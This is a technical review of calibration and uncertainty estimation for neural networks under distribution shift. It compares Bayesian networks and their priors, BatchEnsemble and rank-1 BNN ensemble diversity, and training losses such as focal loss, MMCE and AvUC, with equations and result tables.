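Each sampled network receives its own random disturbance of this size in every hidden unit, while the ordinary network receives none. The disturbances don't cancel in the average because they pass through nonlinear activations first. They would cancel in a linear model, since the weights have mean zero.

Pixels that are always black are only one example of a linear dependence in the data. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every training image. Their joint contribution to a hidden unit is

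$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2)(x_1 + x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - w_2)(x_1 - x_2).$$

The two pixels are equal throughout training, so the second term is zero and the data constrain only the sum of the weights. Under independent Gaussian priors with equal variances, the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. Noise that makes the pixels unequal makes the second term nonzero. Izmailov and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any direction in which the training inputs don't vary. For convolutional layers, what matters is dependencies within the small patches that each filter covers. This fits the pattern of failures. Random noise breaks these dependencies and did the most damage on CIFAR-10, while shifting a digit sideways leaves the patches unchanged and did little harm.

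They also tested the mechanism directly on MNIST. Along directions in which the images hardly vary, the sampled first-layer weights followed the prior almost exactly, while the ordinary network's weights were close to zero. Adding noise along the 50 directions of least variation hurt the Bayesian average but not the ordinary network. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

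### Better priors

The posterior is not mistaken in any of this, because the training data really do contain no information about those weights. The prior is at fault for allowing them to be large. Izmailov and colleagues therefore changed the prior on the first layer to

$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0, \; \alpha \Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. In a direction where the inputs have variance $\sigma^2$, the weights have prior variance $\alpha\sigma^2 + \epsilon$. For the two equal pixels, the difference $w_1 - w_2$ lies in a direction with no variance, so the prior itself now holds it near zero. Computing $\Sigma$ requires the training inputs but not their labels.

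This prior, which they call EmpCov, raised the accuracy of a convolutional network on MNIST with Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%. On corrupted CIFAR-10, it was the only Bayesian variant that consistently matched the deep ensemble on log-likelihood and ECE. It did not help on MNIST with fog or changed brightness, which add roughly the same amount to every pixel. Adding a constant $c$ to an image changes a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of the filter's weights, so they designed a second prior that keeps this sum small. The second prior greatly improved accuracy on both corruptions.

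Neither prior fully solves the problem. The Bayesian average with EmpCov still did worse than a single network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. It also gave no benefit when a few pixels encoded the label in training but not at test time, because those pixels vary a lot and the prior allows them large weights. Heavier-tailed priors, such as the Laplace and Student-t distributions, didn't solve the problem either, nor did sharpening the posterior. All the new experiments used small networks without data augmentation, so the size of the effect in a modern classifier is uncertain.

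### Why cruder approximations escape

Deep ensembles avoid the failure because each member is an ordinary network, with small weights in the directions that the data don't constrain. Variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight avoids part of it. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are independent, their sum and difference have the same variance. The data force the variance of the sum to be small, so the variance of the difference must be small too. The approximation therefore cannot represent the posterior's uncertainty about the difference, which is an advantage under shift. It doesn't help with pixels that are always black, because each weight on such a pixel can match its prior independently of the other weights.

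Izmailov and colleagues compared the accuracy of a fully connected network on MNIST under ordinary training, variational inference and HMC:

| Test images | Single network | Variational inference | HMC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

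They cite Dusenberry and colleagues as an example of approximate inference that does well under shift, but they did not test a rank-1 BNN. Its formula suggests that it should largely escape the problem, because the shared matrix $W$ is not Bayesian. Each weight in $W$ has a single value and an L2 penalty, so a weight attached to an always-black pixel shrinks towards zero. The pixel's random factor $s_j$ keeps its prior distribution, but it multiplies a weight of nearly zero, so the product stays near zero. For the two equal pixels, some randomness remains, in proportion to the learned weight and the narrow spread of the factors.

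This makes it unlikely that a close approximation to the true posterior explains why the rank-1 BNN does well on corrupted images. The random factors clearly help, since extra samples lower the ECE under corruption, but they may work more as dropout does, by exposing the network to noise during training. *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks* (2022) builds on the framework of Dusenberry and colleagues, giving each hidden unit its own random multipliers, and treats a corrupted input as shifting the outputs of every layer. If the multipliers produce shifts similar to those that real corruptions cause, training with them prepares the network for such corruptions. How well this works would then depend on how closely the noise resembles the corruption, and an accurate posterior would not be necessary.

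## Are the members of a rank-1 ensemble different enough?

Averaging an ensemble's predictions lowers confidence under shift only where its members disagree, and the members of a rank-1 ensemble share almost all their weights. In January 2026, Zamyatin and colleagues measured how much BatchEnsemble's members differ, using deep ensembles, whose members share no weights, for comparison. They concluded that BatchEnsemble behaves more like a single network than like an ensemble.

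### Why independently trained networks disagree

The random start largely decides which of many possible solutions a network's training reaches. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested whether these solutions also make different predictions. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and counted the share of test images on which two networks predicted different classes. Inaccurate networks disagree more simply because they make more mistakes, so they divided this share by the error rate. For scale, two networks that are each right 90% of the time on ten classes, with unrelated mistakes, would disagree on

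$$2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1^2 \times \tfrac{8}{9} \approx 0.189$$

of the images. The first term covers images that only one network gets right, and the second covers images that both get wrong in different ways. Independently trained networks stayed below this limit, but they were much more diverse at a given accuracy than networks sampled around one trained solution.

Fort and colleagues produced the sampled networks with dropout, two kinds of Gaussian noise, and steps away from the solution in random directions. Some of these networks lay far from the original in weight space but still made similar predictions. On images of house numbers, the JSD among five independently trained CIFAR-10 networks was 0.384, compared with 0.155 for random directions and 0.034 for independent Gaussian noise on each weight. Their formula sums the members' divergences instead of averaging them, so these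 values are not comparable with the other JSDs in this section. The gap between independent and sampled networks was wider on CIFAR-10-C than on clean images.

Two independent runs differ in their starting weights and in the order they see the training images. Fort and colleagues varied these separately and found that both add diversity, but the starting weights matter more. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes the related finding that, after an early point in training, copies of a network that continue with different batch orders reach solutions that a straight line connects without a large rise in loss. BatchEnsemble's members share their main weight matrices throughout training, so most of their differences have to come from the rank-1 factors.

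### BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10

Zamyatin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 75 epochs with five random seeds. BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble had four members each, and Monte Carlo dropout used four passes. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, and AUROC measures how well confidence separates CIFAR-10 images from house numbers.

| Method | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | NLL, corrupted | Accuracy, corrupted | JSD, corrupted | AUROC, house numbers |
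| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| single network | 0.034 | 0.323 | 2.55 | 55.8% | | 0.893 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.032 | 0.308 | 2.36 | 54.7% | 0.008 | 0.888 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.251 | 2.05 | 57.8% | 0.088 | 0.884 |
| deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.206 | 1.68 | 57.5% | 0.176 | 0.924 |

On corrupted images, BatchEnsemble reduced ECE about an eighth as much as the deep ensemble did. Even this small gain is uncertain, because BatchEnsemble's 95% confidence interval overlaps the single network's. Dropout reduced ECE about three-fifths as much as the deep ensemble did, although Zamyatin and colleagues say they trained that network without dropout and used dropout only for testing.

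A two-class example shows how much disagreement these JSD values represent. If one member assigns a class probability 0.90 and another assigns it 0.81, their JSD is about 0.008, which is BatchEnsemble's average. To reach the deep ensemble's 0.176, the second member would have to assign the class a probability of only about 0.35, and would therefore predict the other class.

On corrupted images, the members' average entropy (total entropy minus JSD) is nearly the same for BatchEnsemble (0.392) and the deep ensemble (0.417). The total entropy, measured after averaging the members' predictions, is 0.400 for BatchEnsemble and 0.593 for the deep ensemble. Most of this difference therefore comes from disagreement between members.

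The comparison with the single network is harder to interpret. Its entropy is only 0.327, lower than that of the deep ensemble's members, although those members are themselves single networks and should have about the same entropy. The single network's entropy is also lower on clean images, at 0.073 against 0.099 for the members. The single network and the ensemble members were evidently trained somewhat differently, and part of the deep ensemble's advantage may come from members that were less confident to begin with.

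More disagreement also didn't guarantee better detection of unfamiliar classes. On house numbers, dropout had a JSD of 0.122 and BatchEnsemble had one of 0.010, but neither had a better AUROC than the single network.

BatchEnsemble saved memory but little training time in this experiment. It had 11.22 million parameters, compared with 11.17 million for the single network and 44.71 million for the deep ensemble. It took 61 minutes to train, compared with 15 for the single network and 75 for the deep ensemble, because Zamyatin and colleagues repeated every batch for each of the four members.

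### Weights and predictions on MNIST

In a convolutional layer, BatchEnsemble rescales whole channels, which might limit how much the members can differ. Zamyatin and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a small fully connected network on MNIST, with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units. They tested it on ordinary digits, corrupted digits and pictures of clothing, and compared the members' predicted classes. They also compared the members' weights by multiplying out each BatchEnsemble member's full matrices and computing the cosine similarity between members.

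BatchEnsemble's members almost never predicted different classes, even for clothing, and the cosine similarity of their weights was close to 1. The deep ensemble's members often disagreed, and their weights had low cosine similarity.

The similarity of nearly 1 is surprising because the members were probably less similar before training. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the initial factors from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, which implies a similarity of about 0.64 in a large layer. If the MNIST network started the same way, training made its members more similar, possibly because the shared matrix has to work for every member at once, which is easier if their factors are alike.

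### How far does the result generalise?

Zamyatin and colleagues concede that their networks were smaller than those of Wen and colleagues and trained for only 75 epochs, compared with up to 375. They attribute most of the discrepancy between the two papers to these differences. They think Wen and colleagues' better results in 2020 came mainly from larger networks rather than ensembling, but they leave measuring diversity in the original settings to future work.

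They also write that the 2020 paper did not analyse how much the members' predictions differ, which is incorrect. Wen and colleagues measured disagreement on CIFAR-10 in the same way as Fort and colleagues. With the full training set, BatchEnsemble's members were more diverse than dropout's but less diverse than independent networks, a gap that they blamed on the limited expressiveness of rank-1 factors. With half the training data or less, BatchEnsemble was about as diverse as independent networks. Accuracy followed the same pattern:

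| Share of training images | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | BatchEnsemble | Independent networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 95.2% | 95.4% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| 50% | 92.2% | 92.4% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| 20% | 82.3% | 84.5% | 86.1% | 86.2% |
| 10% | 69.4% | 71.3% | 76.8% | 76.8% |

Wen and colleagues argue that how different the members remain depends on how far their weights move during training. With few training images, a network can fit its data while staying close to its starting weights, so members that start out different remain different. They expect the same in very large networks, and use this argument to explain why BatchEnsemble gained more accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has fewer images per class, than on CIFAR-10. But the calibration results don't fit this explanation, because BatchEnsemble's ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images was only slightly better than the single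 network's.

The two studies differ in more than size and training time. Wen and colleagues (2020) initialized the factors as random signs and split each batch among the members, while Zamyatin and colleagues (2026) initialized them from a normal distribution and repeated each batch for every member. Both of Wen and colleagues' choices should have made the members more diverse. No experiment tests these differences one at a time, so the near-zero disagreement in the 2026 study may be specific to one common way of running BatchEnsemble.

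The July 2026 survey by Gillis and Trappenberg treats the finding as general. It describes BatchEnsemble's members as near-identical and rates the method "low" for both calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs, meaning that it performs about as well as a plain network or worse. The evidence it cites for this rating is the experiment by Zamyatin and colleagues, so the survey does not independently confirm their finding.

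### Different results on tables and time series

*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, also from January 2026, disputes the conclusion for other kinds of data. It compares ensembles of ten members on five tabular datasets and two time series. For the tables, it creates a shift by removing from the training set all examples with extreme values of either of two influential numerical features. BatchEnsemble matched the deep ensemble on most measures, with and without this shift. On a census dataset used to predict incomes, it had the best NLL, Brier score and ECE of all methods under shift.

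Even here, the members sometimes disagreed far less than those of the deep ensemble. On Californian house prices, the variance between members' predictions rose under shift from 0.001 to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and from 0.001 to 0.386 for the deep ensemble. Still, the two were about equally accurate, and the deep ensemble's NLL was only slightly better. On a dataset of vowel sounds, disagreement rose more for BatchEnsemble. Low disagreement evidently doesn't always mean poor probabilities, at least under shifts this mild, where many of the methods were tied.

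The paper suggests that BatchEnsemble has difficulty learning diverse members in convolutional networks because these networks reuse the same weights across the whole image. It acknowledges that weight reuse can't explain the MNIST result, which came from a fully connected network.

The size of the networks may also matter. The tabular networks had two hidden layers of 32 units, connected by 1,024 shared weights. The ten members' own factors and biases added another 960 parameters between these layers. In the ResNet-18 of Zamyatin and colleagues, all four members' factors together added only 0.4% to the parameter count. Members should be able to differ more when a much larger share of their parameters is separate. An ablation in the same paper indirectly supports this, since the performance of a ten-layer network got significantly worse when fewer than eight layers had separate factors for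 each member.

### Are rank-1 Bayesian networks more diverse?

Zamyatin and colleagues did not test a rank-1 BNN, so their conclusion may not apply to it. Dusenberry and colleagues had compared rank-1 BNNs with BatchEnsemble in 2020. Near the end of training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they measured how often two members predicted different classes, averaged this over all pairs and divided it by the error rate. By this measure, the rank-1 BNN's components disagreed more than BatchEnsemble's members, at equal or better accuracy.

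They attribute this to the spread of each component. BatchEnsemble can place several of its fixed members in the same valley of the loss, where they make almost the same predictions. A component with learned variance can cover a wide valley by itself.

But the measurement mixes disagreement between components with disagreement within them. Each component's prediction depends on a random draw of its factors, so two draws from a single component would also disagree on some images. A higher score therefore doesn't show that the components found different solutions, and Fort and colleagues found that sampling around one solution produces less diversity than finding different ones. The comparison also used ordinary test images and left out deep ensembles. The rank-1 BNN's good calibration on corrupted images, and its improvement with extra samples, suggest that its disagreement is useful. But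 nobody has yet measured how much of the disagreement in these experiments comes from differences between components and how much from noise within them.

### What can theory settle?

Dusenberry and colleagues prove that rank-1 noise can have the same effect as noise on the full weight matrix. This seems to conflict with a proof by Zamyatin and colleagues that BatchEnsemble can reach almost none of the weights available to a deep ensemble.

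The 2020 theorem concerns small changes around one trained solution $W^*$. Suppose that the output factors are fixed at 1 and that the input factors $s$ vary randomly around 1 with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Each weight then changes by

$$\Delta W_{ij} = W^*_{ij}\,(s_j - 1),$$

so the covariance between two weight changes is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta W_{ij}\, \Delta W_{kl}\bigr] = W^*_{ij}\, \Sigma_{jl}\, W^*_{kl}.$$

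The theorem assumes that the noise on the full matrix has this multiplicative covariance. (The paper prints the index of $\Sigma$ as $jk$, but its proof requires $jl$.) To second order near an optimum, the expected change in the network's score depends on the noise only through its covariance, so both kinds of noise change the score by the same amount on average.

The theorem depends on the assumption of multiplicative noise, under which all weights leading out of one input grow or shrink by the same percentage. If each weight varied independently, as in an ordinary variational BNN, the covariance would have a different form and the theorem would not apply. The theorem also does not cover the distance between separate solutions, which is where deep ensembles get most of their diversity.

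The 2026 observation is about which sets of weights the members can have. If two members share $W$, dividing one member's matrix by the other's, entry by entry, always gives a matrix of rank 1. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Dividing $B$ by $A$ elementwise gives a matrix with three ones and a 2, which has rank 2, so no BatchEnsemble can contain both $A$ and $B$, although they differ in a single weight. A deep ensemble with $K$ members has $Kmn$ free weights in a layer, while BatchEnsemble has only $mn + K(m+n)$ parameters. The weights BatchEnsemble can represent form a lower-dimensional subset of the deep ensemble's weight space, with measure zero, like a line in a plane.

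However, members restricted to a measure-zero set of weights can still make very different predictions. In a two-class network without biases, suppose two members are identical except that the output factors in the last layer are 1 for one member and −1 for the other. Their logits have opposite signs, so they disagree on every image. BatchEnsemble can represent this pair, but training would not produce it, because one of the two would be wrong most of the time.

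Members with different weights can also compute the same function. Suppose two members are identical except that one has twice the output factor for a hidden unit and half the matching input factor in the next layer. With the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the two changes cancel (again without biases), so both members make the same prediction on every input. Neither theorem can therefore replace measuring how often trained members disagree on shifted data.

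### Ways to increase diversity

Diversity has a precise value for an ensemble that combines its members by a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. With $\bar p$ for the combined prediction, $p_k$ for member $k$'s prediction and $y$ for the true class,

$$-\log \bar p(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(-\log p_k(y)\bigr) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, p_k).$$

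The ensemble's NLL is the members' mean NLL minus a term for their diversity. Gillis and Trappenberg present a more detailed version of this equation, which Wood and colleagues proved in 2023, and warn that changes that raise diversity often also make the members worse. Rank-1 ensembles normally average probabilities, so the equation doesn't hold exactly for them, but they face the same trade-off.

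In the usual version of BatchEnsemble, all nine weights of a 3-by-3 filter share one scaling factor. Zamyatin and colleagues gave each filter its own pair of three-number vectors instead, so that its weights could be scaled by different amounts. On the corrupted images, disagreement between members (JSD) rose from 0.008 to 0.039 and calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.308 to 0.275, but accuracy dropped from 54.7% to 52.1%. Most of the added uncertainty came from the members becoming less confident, as their average entropy rose from 0.392 to 0.505. The variant also loses most of the memory saving, because each member needs six extra numbers for every nine shared weights. With four members, a layer is almost as large as four separate ones.

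Changing the starting values takes less compute. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* tried orthogonal starting factors, with a penalty to encourage orthogonality during training, and found no benefit over random signs. Giving the factors a higher learning rate than the shared weights would let them move further but would not push them apart.

A repulsive term in the loss would push the members to differ. *How Good is a Single Basin?* cites D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), who used such terms on weights or predictions to keep an ensemble from collapsing into one solution. Combining the members with dropout is simpler. Fort and colleagues found that sampling around each solution adds to the benefit of separate initializations, which is consistent with the good results Wen and colleagues got for BatchEnsemble with dropout.

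Other efficient ensembles share less of the network, or share it differently:

- Masksembles gives each member a fixed mask that switches off some of the units, so the overlap between masks controls how similar the members are.
- MIMO, short for multi-input multi-output, trains one network to classify several images at once, each with its own output. At test time, all inputs receive the same image and the network averages the outputs.
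- Packed-Ensembles runs several narrower networks side by side within one, using grouped convolutions that keep their channels apart.
- TreeNets share the early layers and then branch into separate networks, so an earlier branching point allows more diversity but needs more parameters.

Gillis and Trappenberg rate Masksembles "medium" for both calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs, above BatchEnsemble and below deep ensembles. They base this rating on the paper that introduced Masksembles, and they caution that their ratings combine studies with different networks and datasets.

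The most direct way to avoid shared weights is to train several small networks independently. Wen and colleagues compared four separate 14-layer networks with a four-member, 32-layer BatchEnsemble that used slightly less memory. BatchEnsemble was more accurate on clean images, with 95.9% against 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and 80.3% against 79.1% on CIFAR-100. They did not compare calibration. In the 2020 benchmark of Dusenberry and colleagues, however, an ensemble of small independent networks was much better calibrated than BatchEnsemble on both corrupted CIFAR datasets.

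## Can training a network for calibration replace an ensemble?

Every ensemble, even one made of small networks, has to run several members for each prediction. In-training calibration uses a single network and changes its loss or labels to make it less overconfident. This adds no compute at prediction time. Krishnan and Tickoo made the strongest claim for this approach in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization* (2020), where they reported lower calibration errors than deep ensembles on corrupted images.

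### Why cross-entropy leads to overconfidence

Researchers call the NLL cross-entropy when they use it as a training loss. With two classes and a logit gap $g$ in favour of the true class, the loss on one image and its slope are

$$\ell(g) = \ln(1 + e^{-g}), \qquad \ell'(g) = -\frac{1}{1 + e^{g}}.$$

The slope of the loss shrinks as the gap between the logits grows, but it never reaches zero. A gap of 4 gives a loss of 0.018, and a gap of 8 gives 0.0003. As Guo and colleagues observed, higher confidence therefore keeps lowering the loss even when the network classifies every training image correctly. Larger weights alone can raise confidence. Doubling the weights and biases of the last layer doubles all the logits, including those for test images that the network gets wrong.

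Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, observed this in a 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs. After they cut the learning rate at epoch 150, the average NLL on test images rose. The increase came entirely from misclassified images, as the NLL of correctly classified ones kept falling. The entropy of the predictions fell in both groups, so the network was becoming more confident in its wrong predictions as well as its correct ones. Stopping the cross-entropy network earlier, at a point chosen by validation ECE, improved its calibration but led to a much higher test error.

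### Label smoothing and entropy regularisation

Label smoothing gives the loss a minimum at a finite gap. It mixes the usual label, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, with a flat distribution over the $C$ classes:

$$\tilde{y}_c = (1 - \lambda)\, y_c + \frac{\lambda}{C}$$

Entropy regularisation leaves the labels alone and subtracts a multiple of the prediction's entropy from the loss:

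$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ER}} = -\log p_y - \alpha H(p)$$

Take ten classes and the strengths that Roschewitz and colleagues used, $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The smoothed label is 0.955 for the true class and 0.005 for each of the others. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the labels, so the best logit gap is

$$\ln\frac{0.955}{0.005} \approx 5.25,$$

and any larger gap raises the loss. For entropy regularisation, setting the derivative to zero gives a best gap of $1/(\alpha p_y)$, which is about 10. The table shows the resulting optimum for a training image that the network can fit freely.

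| Loss | Best logit gap | Best confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cross-entropy | unlimited | 1 |
| entropy regularisation | 10.0 | 0.9996 |
| label smoothing | 5.25 | 0.955 |
| both together | 4.66 | 0.921 |

At this strength, entropy regularisation alone hardly limits the network's confidence on an unambiguous training image. With ordinary labels, when confidence is 0.955, the gradient pushing it up is still about twice as strong as the entropy term's gradient pushing it down. Label smoothing removes the upward gradient at 0.955, so the same entropy term can lower confidence by a further three percentage points.

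Both methods apply the same limit to all training images, even when high confidence would be justified. In *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings*, Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues (2018) object to this because some uses depend on highly confident predictions. A hospital, for example, saves the cost of manual screening only for patients whose result is nearly certain.

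### Focal loss

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each image by a factor that shrinks as the probability of the true class rises:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{focal}} = -(1 - p_y)^{\gamma} \log p_y$$

With $\gamma = 0$ it is ordinary cross-entropy. For larger $\gamma$, Mukhoti and colleagues show that the gradient at the last layer is the cross-entropy gradient times

$$(1-p_y)^{\gamma} - \gamma\, p_y (1-p_y)^{\gamma-1} \log p_y.$$

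For $\gamma = 3$, this factor is 0.39 at $p_y = 0.5$ and 0.004 at $p_y = 0.9$. The gap therefore almost stops growing once the network is fairly sure of the right answer, although the loss still has its minimum at $p_y = 1$. They also prove that focal loss is an upper bound on the divergence between labels and predictions minus $\gamma$ times the entropy of the predictions, which relates it to entropy regularisation. In their recommended version, $\gamma$ is 5 for images with $p_y$ below 0.2 and 3 for all others.

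However, focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a group of photographs look alike to the network, and 90% show cats and 10% show dogs. Minimising the expected cross-entropy gives a confidence of 0.90, which is correct. Minimising the expected focal loss gives 0.77 for $\gamma = 1$ and 0.65 for $\gamma = 3$. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that the optimum is correct when every label is certain. But when similar inputs have different labels, focal loss favours underconfidence. This improves calibration only to the extent that it offsets overconfidence from other sources. On a set of film reviews, their network with $\gamma$ fixed at 3 had an ECE of 0.161, more than double that of cross-entropy, and needed a temperature of 0.5 to raise its confidence.

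### Losses that estimate the calibration error

ECE itself makes a poor training loss because it jumps when a prediction moves from one bin to the next. Kumar and colleagues replaced the bins with a kernel, a function that measures how close two confidences are. For a batch of $m$ images with confidences $\hat p_i$, and with $a_i = 1$ for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, their maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) is given by

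$$\text{MMCE}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{i,j} (a_i - \hat p_i)(a_j - \hat p_j)\, e^{-|\hat p_i - \hat p_j| / 0.4}.$$

Training minimises the NLL plus a multiple of the MMCE. If 19 of 20 predictions are right and all have confidence 0.95, the MMCE is zero, because the 19 small shortfalls cancel the one large excess. If all 20 have confidence 1, it is 0.05. One confident mistake therefore lowers the confidence that minimises the MMCE for the correct predictions in the same batch. This works only if the batch contains mistakes. If the network classifies every training image correctly, the MMCE is lowest when every confidence is 1, which is also the optimum for the NLL. Kumar and colleagues partly compensate by giving the few wrong predictions as much total weight as the correct ones.

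They report that their CIFAR-10 network made 72% of its predictions at 99.7% confidence, compared with 40% at 99.6% after temperature scaling and 7% at 96.9% with an entropy penalty. But in a later comparison by Mukhoti and colleagues, MMCE barely improved the ECE before temperature scaling. The table shows part of that comparison, using the recommended version of focal loss. The last column gives the temperature that minimized ECE on validation data.

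| Data | Loss | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | Temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | cross-entropy | 0.175 | 0.034 | 2.1 |
| | label smoothing | 0.078 | 0.040 | 1.1 |
| | MMCE | 0.153 | 0.024 | 1.8 |
| | focal loss | 0.045 | 0.020 | 1.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | cross-entropy | 0.153 | 0.055 | 1.4 |
| | label smoothing | 0.152 | 0.065 | 0.7 |
| | MMCE | 0.130 | 0.056 | 1.3 |
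| | focal loss | 0.018 | 0.018 | 1.0 |
| Film reviews | cross-entropy | 0.074 | 0.026 | 1.8 |
| | label smoothing | 0.048 | 0.041 | 1.2 |
| | MMCE | 0.050 | 0.040 | 1.5 |
| | focal loss | 0.092 | 0.018 | 0.7 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, cross-entropy and label smoothing had nearly the same ECE, but the cross-entropy network was overconfident and the label-smoothing network underconfident, as their temperatures of 1.4 and 0.7 show. Focal loss had the lowest ECE after temperature scaling on all three datasets, but on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, scaling made its advantage over cross-entropy much smaller.

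The test data in this table all come from the same distribution as the training data. For shifted data, Mukhoti and colleagues measured only how well entropy separates images like the training data from other images. With focal loss, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 images with strong Gaussian noise rose from 0.78 to 0.85 in one network and from 0.81 to 0.87 in another. Predictions on noisy images therefore became less certain relative to those on clean images, but AUROC does not measure whether confidence matched accuracy.

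Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021), in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, kept the bins and made them overlap. A prediction belongs to every bin to some degree, with a share in bin $j$ of

$$u_j(\hat p) = \frac{e^{-(\hat p - \xi_j)^2/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-(\hat p - \xi_k)^2/\tau}},$$

where $\xi_j$ is the centre of the bin and $\tau$ sets how far the bins overlap. The resulting soft-binned ECE changes smoothly with the confidences, so gradient descent can minimise it along with the usual loss. On CIFAR-100, their losses lowered the ECE by 82% compared with cross-entropy, and by 70% compared with cross-entropy plus temperature scaling. Accuracy fell by 0.7% in relative terms. They squared the gaps before averaging them, so these percentages are not directly comparable with reductions in the ordinary ECE.

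On corrupted images, they found that calibration losses as a group gave better uncertainty estimates than cross-entropy followed by temperature scaling, although their own losses were not always the best. They did not compare any of these losses with ensembles or Bayesian networks. They also used the soft-binned ECE to fit the temperature after training, which worked better under corruption than fitting it by NLL. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) also uses a soft-binned error for correction after training.

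### Accuracy versus uncertainty

The loss from Krishnan and Tickoo aims for low uncertainty on correct predictions and high uncertainty on wrong ones. It compares each prediction's entropy $u_i$ with a threshold and sorts the predictions into four groups: accurate and certain (AC), accurate and uncertain (AU), inaccurate and certain (IC), and inaccurate and uncertain (IU). The accuracy-versus-uncertainty calibration loss (AvUC) is

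$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AvUC}} = \log\left(1 + \frac{n_{AU} + n_{IC}}{n_{AC} + n_{IU}}\right).$$

If 82 of 100 predictions fall into the two desirable groups, the loss is $\log(1 + 18/82)$, or about 0.20. If all 100 do, the loss is zero. The entropy threshold is set after a few epochs of ordinary training, halfway between the mean entropy of correct predictions and that of wrong ones.

Counts have no useful gradient, so training replaces each count with a sum. A certain but wrong prediction, for example, contributes

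$$(1 - \hat p_i)(1 - \tanh u_i)$$

to $n_{IC}$. Karandikar and colleagues noticed that this term can have the wrong effect. With two classes, a mistake at confidence 0.80 contributes 0.11, and the same mistake at confidence 0.95 contributes only 0.04, so the loss can fall as the network becomes surer of its error. In their experiments, adding AvUC to ordinary networks produced poor calibration. They repaired it by removing the confidence factors and softening the threshold.

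Krishnan and Tickoo, by contrast, improved the calibration of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Its ECE fell from 0.046 to 0.034 on clean images and from 0.315 to 0.232 at the highest severity of corruption. But their main results come from a different kind of model.

### The comparison with deep ensembles

Krishnan and Tickoo added AvUC to Bayesian networks with an independent Gaussian for every weight, fitted by variational inference. They used a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, and tested both on 16 kinds of corruption at five severities. For the plain network, temperature scaling and the deep ensemble, they used stored predictions from Ovadia and colleagues' benchmark, so the networks were not all trained in the same way. The table gives means over the 16 corruptions at severity 5.

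| Method | ECE, CIFAR-10 | NLL, CIFAR-10 | ECE, ImageNet | NLL, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| plain network | 0.315 | 2.65 | 0.194 | 5.23 |
| temperature scaling | 0.199 | 1.85 | 0.160 | 5.09 |
| deep ensemble | 0.161 | 1.78 | 0.088 | 4.60 |
| variational network | 0.239 | 2.02 | 0.119 | 4.87 |
| variational network, temperature fitted with AvUC | 0.159 | 1.73 | 0.080 | 4.86 |
| variational network, trained with AvUC | 0.137 | 1.63 | 0.054 | 4.71 |

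The variational network trained with AvUC has the lowest mean ECE on both datasets. On ImageNet, its ECE varies less with corruption severity than any other method's, including the ensemble's. The ensemble has a better NLL on ImageNet and a slightly better Brier score on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, it also has a marginally lower median ECE (0.105 against 0.111), so AvUC's advantage in the mean there comes from the worst corruptions.

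Much of the improvement did not require a new training loss. For the second-last row, Krishnan and Tickoo took the ordinary variational network and fitted a temperature after training by minimising AvUC instead of NLL. This alone achieved about 80% of AvUC's reduction in ECE on CIFAR-10 and 60% on ImageNet, and brought the ECE slightly below the ensemble's.

The result also doesn't show that one ordinary network can replace an ensemble, because the variational network stores a mean and a spread for every weight and averages its predictions over 128 samples, although Krishnan and Tickoo say that fewer gave similar results. The ordinary network with AvUC is the relevant test of a substitute that uses less memory and computation. Its ECE on the most corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 0.232, higher than that of temperature scaling (0.199) or the ensemble (0.161).

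These results are six years old, and the comparison includes neither BatchEnsemble nor a rank-1 BNN. Dusenberry and colleagues used a larger CIFAR-10 network and averaged over all severities, so their figures don't show whether a rank-1 BNN or AvUC does better.

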